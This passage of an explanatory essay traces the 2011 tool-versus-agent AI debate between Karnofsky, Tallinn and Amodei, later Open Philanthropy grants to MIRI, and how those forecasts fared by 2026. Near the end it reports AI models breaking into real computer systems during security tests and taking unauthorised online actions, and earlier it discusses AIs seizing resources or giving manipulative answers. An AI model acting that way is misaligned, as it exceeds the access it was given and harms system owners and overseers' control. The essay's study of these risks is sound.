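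Yudkowsky did not think the institute was working on the wrong problem, even if Karnofsky was right about the GMAGI. In his view, an AI that advises and an AI that acts would be much more alike inside than outside, since both need a model of the world and a way to find the user within it. He would want mostly the same team to build either, with less emphasis on the mathematics of self-modification if they could avoid it.

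He also wrote that Tallinn did not seem to dispute that Friendly AI skills would be useless for a GMAGI. Tallinn's emails are more mixed. On 15 May he agreed that Friendliness research would probably not help much once a GMAGI existed, though it might help somebody build a Friendly AI first. On 17 May he wrote that the institute's work was relevant to the GMAGI. His reasons were that someone had to study this type of AGI along with the others before it was too late, that the institute's work made it more likely that safety-conscious people would build it, and that those people would benefit from safety tools. On 22 June he told Karnofsky that the argument against the institute required showing that no significant part of its work would apply. He granted that this was probably true if the GMAGI came first, had no side effects and was not used to create another AGI.

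Yudkowsky overlooked a clear denial, but Tallinn had not made Yudkowsky's argument. Tallinn's reasons were about awareness and unspecified tools, and he admitted that he did not know all of the institute's work. Yudkowsky answered Karnofsky more directly by claiming that you can't build a safe adviser without solving many of the same technical problems.

### Karnofsky's answer in the comments

Karnofsky replied under Yudkowsky's post with an example based on AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent. If somebody could build an efficient approximation of AIXI, he argued, they could have the program calculate the best policy, print it in readable form and answer questions about its effects, without including any code to carry it out. People would adjust the program until the policy looked safe, then carry out the policy by other means. They would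 automate more only after the program had proved reliable. Karnofsky thought experimenting this way was better than trying to develop a theory of Friendliness before any AGI existed.

Yudkowsky answered that AIXI can only have goals about its own sensory input, and nobody knew how to give it a goal about the outside world. Even a useful answer to "What will the effects be?" depends on which effects people care about. Two plans for rescuing your grandmother from a burning house might differ in whether her music collection survives. The system has to pick out that difference, because a list of every effect would be too long to read.

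Karnofsky thought ordinary software developers had repeatedly overcome such problems. His example was Google Maps, which has limited inputs and doesn't think like a person, yet makes useful predictions and displays them clearly. Yudkowsky objected to arguing from whichever analogy each side preferred, which he called "reference class tennis". His counterexample was the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. It blended 107 algorithms, and he thought its recommendations would be much harder to explain. Karnofsky guessed that its developers had good interfaces for understanding them.

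Another commenter had a better objection to the analogy. The programmers of Google Maps know in advance that the answer is a route and that a map is a good way to show it. A general system would have to work out for itself how to explain a plan in any field, including ones its programmers never considered. Karnofsky accepted that AGI might require a substantially different approach from normal software, but he did not see why this favoured proving safety in advance over building a tool and testing it.

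### Whose scenario needs more to go right?

On 24 June 2011 Tallinn tried to restate Karnofsky's position as the view that, barring disruptive events such as a nuclear war, there was at least a 99% chance that three things would all be true: the first AGI would be a GMAGI, it would have no side effects such as seizing resources or giving manipulative answers, and nobody would use it to create another kind of AGI. Tallinn gave the combination less than a 10% chance simply because it had "too many ANDs", and probably less than 1% after considering other evidence.

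If the three conditions are independent, the probability that all three hold is the product of their individual probabilities. To reach 99% overall, each needs a probability of about 99.7%. At 46% each, the total is about 10%, and at 22% each it is about 1%. Someone who was 90% sure of each would get 73%.

So the number of conditions can't by itself justify Tallinn's 10%. He could get that figure by multiplying three probabilities only if he also thought at least some of the conditions were fairly unlikely. The conditions are probably not independent, since a cautious developer would make all three more likely. If they always held or failed together, a 46% chance of each would mean a 46% chance of all three.

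Karnofsky replied that this wasn't exactly his position, though it might be close enough for now. He thought the GMAGI accounted for most of the probability of AGI scenarios, but that these scenarios were together much less likely than the alternatives, in which narrow AI made the institute's work moot first or the whole framework was wrong. He therefore didn't need to be 99% sure of the GMAGI. If he gave AGI scenarios a 10% chance in total and the GMAGI 80% of that, only 2% would be left for the kind of AGI the institute was preparing for.

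He pointed out that each of them thought the other's scenario was the one that required many conditions to hold. He doubted that they disagreed about the mathematics, but they had no well-defined probabilities to put into it.

Karnofsky and Tallinn couldn't find out by multiplying probabilities whether a powerful predictor would have side effects or whether its owners would resist adding a loop. A low probability for the GMAGI also wouldn't show that the institute's research was valuable. Even if the first AGI were an agent, the research would have to be correct, ready in time and acceptable to the people building the AGI. Tallinn suggested that they next list the arguments for and against each part of the GMAGI scenario and see how these changed the probabilities. To decide about the institute, they would have needed to do the same for its own scenario.

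## From critic to funder, and how the 2011 forecasts have fared

### The 2012 essay

In May 2012 Karnofsky turned his side of the exchange into a long public critique. Amodei and others commented on a draft. GiveWell Labs was now open to any kind of charity, which brought the institute within GiveWell's scope, but Karnofsky announced that GiveWell still did not plan to recommend it. He posted the essay only on LessWrong, where he expected everyone interested to see it. He described the exchange with Tallinn as a longer but less clear statement of some of the same views.

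His first objection went further than the emails. He imagined that the institute had built an AGI it believed to be Friendly, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument for its safety. He put the probability that switching it on would lead to an outcome as bad as unfriendly AI at over 90%. After decades of practice, cryptographers still publish security proofs that are wrong or that prove the wrong thing, and he expected a proof of Friendliness to be harder. Even if the designers got the values right, they might get the AGI's model of the world wrong. He thought complex plans usually fail without chances to try something, see what happens and adjust.

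On its own, this is an argument that the problem is very hard, which the institute had been saying for years. It counts against the institute only if there is a safer way to build AGI, and Karnofsky thought AGI would be safer if built as a tool. He argued that the institute was encouraging people to build agents, so any effect it had on the risk of extinction would be to increase it. He thought the institute was far more likely to have no effect.

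He also gave a probability of over 90% that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would end up seeming nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant. One reason was that programmers often can't separate intelligence from helpfulness. For example, as far as he knew, the only way to judge the intelligence of Apple's assistant Siri was to see how much it helped people. Something like Friendliness might therefore be part of any successful AGI, even if nobody had a theory of it. Amodei had made a similar point on the call, without giving a probability.

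Karnofsky criticised the institute more bluntly than he had in 2011. He had read most of its public arguments and found no clear answer to his objections. Its supporters seemed to believe they were unusually rational, but he saw no achievements to match. Its core staff appeared to spend more time on blog posts and rationality training than on AI. A theft of $118,803 in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget, also bothered him. He suggested that donors who cared about existential risk put their money into a fund for later use, because withholding it from the institute would probably do more for the institute's mission than giving it.

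Muehlhauser, the institute's director, had read a draft and said the complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or incorrect but not yet answered in clear writing. Karnofsky counted this in the institute's favour. Muehlhauser then posted a list of improvements made since September 2011. The institute now had a strategic plan, monthly progress reports, a working donor database and a list of its research problems. Three or four people regularly checked the bank accounts, and the institute had won court judgments to recover much of the stolen money. He expected more peer-reviewed publications in 2012 than in all previous years combined. He said all this brought the institute only to a "basic" level of organisation.

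Karnofsky had promised to read up to 50,000 words of authorised replies. The institute sent 13,940 words, including Yudkowsky's defence of its work on agents. Karnofsky responded that the broader the institute made its mission, the more impressive its team would have to be. Muehlhauser's list showed that someone was now managing the institute, but it couldn't show that the research was good.

### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

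Karnofsky explained what happened next in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, his 2016 account for Open Philanthropy. The change he ranked as most important concerned his view of experts and had little to do with how AI works. In 2012 he had assumed that any sufficiently important subject has a community of recognised experts. The people he took to be the experts on AI did not endorse the institute, so he inferred that they had strong counterarguments and weren't bothering to state them. His best guess was that these counterarguments concerned tools and agents.

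Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and started meeting people who worked on AI. They gave him the impression that most of their colleagues were uninterested in the risk or afraid of looking unserious, but had no concrete reasons to dismiss it. In 2014 Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, whose message Karnofsky considered very similar to MIRI's, though more carefully put. The book drew a great deal of praise, whereas he would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore or pan it. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, agreed that there was a "value alignment problem", the difficulty of giving AI goals that match human values. Karnofsky found the published criticisms of the book unconvincing. He also noticed that no AI researcher was using his argument about tools, which made him doubt that it mattered much.

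A conference on AI risk in early 2015 convinced Karnofsky that there were no hidden counterarguments to Bostrom's arguments, and that no field had experts on the subject. He did not, however, read the open letter that followed the conference as a clear endorsement of Bostrom's arguments.

This is good evidence that AI researchers had no decisive objection. It is weaker evidence that MIRI was right about the risk, and almost no evidence about whether MIRI's research would help. Karnofsky already had some of this evidence in February 2011, when he heard about Tallinn's failed search for a good rebuttal. That account was second-hand and came from an interested party, but it supported the same conclusion that Karnofsky reached four years later.

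Other factors mattered less to him. He learned more about deep learning, in which large networks learn from data, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Reinforcement learning might make it much easier to build an effective agent than an effective tool. Both methods also seemed to make it extremely hard to see how a system reaches its answers, and his Google Maps AGI had depended on people being able to inspect its plans. In 2012 he had known that either difficulty was possible but thought both unlikely. He did not drop the idea altogether, and a report on AI risk from Open Philanthropy still called it plausible that advanced tools would come before agents.

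Karnofsky had also become more willing to trust careful reasoning where feedback is scarce, partly because he had read about the history of science and philanthropy. MIRI had improved its operations and become more focused.

Karnofsky didn't feel that he had been "mistaken", which he took to mean that he should have changed his mind sooner and easily could have, or that he had held his views for bad reasons such as stubbornness or not wanting to associate with low-status people. He thought his old views had been fairly coherent and that it had taken new evidence to change them, though he allowed that others had informed themselves better in the same time and had reasonably disagreed. He also said his new views might be just as flawed. He acknowledged that this was all self-assessment, but in 2012 he had listed what would change his mind, including impressive endorsements.

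### The grants to MIRI

Open Philanthropy first funded MIRI in August 2016, with $500,000, and explained at length why it wasn't giving more. MIRI chose five recent results for review from its main research programme, "Agent Foundations", which studied highly reliable reasoning in the abstract. Four technical advisers, including Amodei, and eight outside academics helped review them, and a staff member spent about 100 hours trying to understand the programme. With one notable exception, reviewers generally found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the work as a whole to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision.

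The advisers also agreed that the research was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Amodei had expressed a similar worry on the 2011 call. Open Philanthropy therefore decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years. It gave the smaller sum because it was unsure of its judgement, because MIRI might bring more researchers into the field, and because MIRI had been writing about the alignment problem in depth since 2001, when very few others were.

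MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. If MIRI was right, their verdict is weaker evidence about the research than it seems. But a donor then has as little evidence to rely on as in 2011.

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half of its budget. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* attributes the increase largely to a very favourable review from one outstanding machine-learning researcher. The review covered MIRI's work on "logical induction", a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical after weighing its advisers' views, but it now saw a more robust case that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely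 valuable.

MIRI received another $150,000 in 2018 to help programmers move into AI safety. The next two general grants were $2,652,500 in 2019 and $7,703,750 in 2020, both over two years. A committee set the amounts, and Open Philanthropy wrote in 2020 that it saw the pros and cons much as before. According to MIRI (2020), $1.46 million of the 2020 grant came from Ben Delo, a co-founder of a cryptocurrency exchange. Together with money still due from the 2019 grant, the 2020 grant covered roughly 60% of MIRI's expected budget for two years.

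The five grants total about $14.8 million. They show how much Karnofsky's organisation had changed its view of the importance of the problem and of whether MIRI was worth sustaining. Its view of the research, which he and Tallinn had mostly argued about, had changed much less.

### Where the three speakers are now

All three people on the 2011 call now have ties to Anthropic. Dario Amodei is chief executive of the company, which was valued at $183 billion in November 2025 (Smith 2025). Karnofsky joined in early 2025 and works on preparing for the risks of advanced AI. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister. Tallinn led the company's first large funding round in 2021. He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from AI and other technologies, and in 2023 he signed its open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most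 powerful models.

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei took the danger of misaligned AI seriously but objected to treating it as inevitable. He thought people who did so mistook a vague conceptual argument for proof, which is much the same complaint he made in 2011. Neither he nor Tallinn seems to have commented publicly on the exchange. Karnofsky discussed it in 2012, and Open Philanthropy later listed it among the conversations that informed its report on AI risk.

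### The 2011 claims in December 2026

| Claim in 2011 | Made by | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will advise by default, and people will let it act only once they are very confident it is safe | Karnofsky | Right about early chatbots, wrong about what followed |
| A simple loop can turn a predictor into an agent | Tallinn | Mostly right |
| People will have to understand general intelligence before they can build it | Karnofsky | Looks wrong, though nobody has built a full AGI |
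| Developers will use early systems to help build later ones | Tallinn | Right |
| AI tools will make the institute's research moot before AGI arrives | Karnofsky | Has not happened in the way he expected |
| "Friendly" and "unfriendly" may not apply to what actually happens | Amodei | Right about the theory, wrong about the basic question |
| There is at least a 10% chance of AGI by mid-2031 | Tallinn | Still running |

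For a few years after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, people mostly used general-purpose models as Karnofsky had imagined, asking a question, reading the answer and deciding what to do. Companies then connected the models to web browsers, files and code because customers will pay more for a finished job than for instructions.

They did not wait until they were very confident of safety. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examined cases in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had put them online. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described a separate case in which the UK AI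 Security Institute deliberately gave a model internet access and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online.

These were tests, and Karnofsky had always wanted people to experiment before trusting a system. But testers can only find out what an agent will do by letting it act, so they must take some of the risk before they have the confidence he was counting on. In the misconfigured tests, the models had internet access that nobody had decided to give them.

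The tool idea still has serious defenders. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (February 2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" without goals of its own. One part would develop theories to explain data, and another would use them to answer questions, stating how uncertain it was. The system could help with research or check an agent's actions before the agent took them. This is much closer to Karnofsky's GMAGI than to anything the leading companies sell. It may well be safer, but contrary to his prediction, developers have not built this kind of system by default.

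Tallinn's "master" program is now standard software. A language model is first trained to predict text. To make an agent, a programmer writes a loop that sends the model a goal, runs whatever command it produces, adds the result to the text and asks for the next command. This loop was as easy to write as Tallinn said, but it wasn't enough to make a good agent. The earliest popular versions, in 2023, often repeated the same steps without making progress, and companies have since used reinforcement learning to make models better at long tasks. Karnofsky was wrong to think that sensible people wouldn't be tempted to add such a loop.

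Karnofsky's 2011 argument from chess held up until 2017, when David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind published *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. They gave their program AlphaZero the rules and had it play against itself. Within four hours it was outperforming Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs, and it went on to win 28 games of a 100-game match and draw the rest. Karnofsky had allowed for this in theory, but he doubted that the same approach would work for general intelligence, where he thought a program would have no way to measure its own improvement.

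Language models got around this. Their developers had an enormous amount of human writing and could judge a model by how accurately it predicted the next word, so nobody needed to know what intelligence consists of. Nobody fully understands the resulting models either. Karnofsky deserves credit for putting prediction at the centre of his imagined AGI, but he expected people to work out the human method and program it. Instead, they trained machines on what people had written.

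Developers now use early systems to build later ones, as Tallinn expected. AI companies have their current models write and test much of the code for the next ones. Karnofsky had also expected developers to use early systems, but only in ways that were clearly safe, such as asking for suggestions and considering them. An agent that writes and runs its own code has more freedom than a system that only makes suggestions.

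MIRI's technical research has lost its central place. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. It thought that alignment research, including its own, had gone too slowly to succeed in time. Karnofsky was therefore right to doubt that the work would be decisive, but for the wrong reason, since he had expected narrow AIs, such as a philosopher AI, to overtake it. Instead, a single kind of model has become useful for philosophy, programming and much else, and each new version is both a better research tool and a step towards AGI.

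Amodei's objection has held up better than Karnofsky's as a criticism of the research. The institute had prepared for a program that has an explicit goal and rewrites its own code, but companies instead trained networks whose goals, if they have any, nobody wrote down. Still, the basic question remains under the name of alignment, a word Anthropic used when it judged its own models' break-ins. This also counts heavily against Karnofsky's 2012 estimate that the distinction between good and bad goals would almost certainly prove irrelevant.

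Tallinn's forecast of an "at least 10%" chance of AGI by mid-2031 has about four and a half years to run. In June 2011 he defined a full AGI as one that performs every intellectual task better than the best human teams, and no AI yet meets that standard. If none does by mid-2031, that won't prove him wrong, because his forecast allows up to a 90% chance of that outcome. AGI's arrival wouldn't settle his argument with Karnofsky either, because Karnofsky never disputed the estimate.
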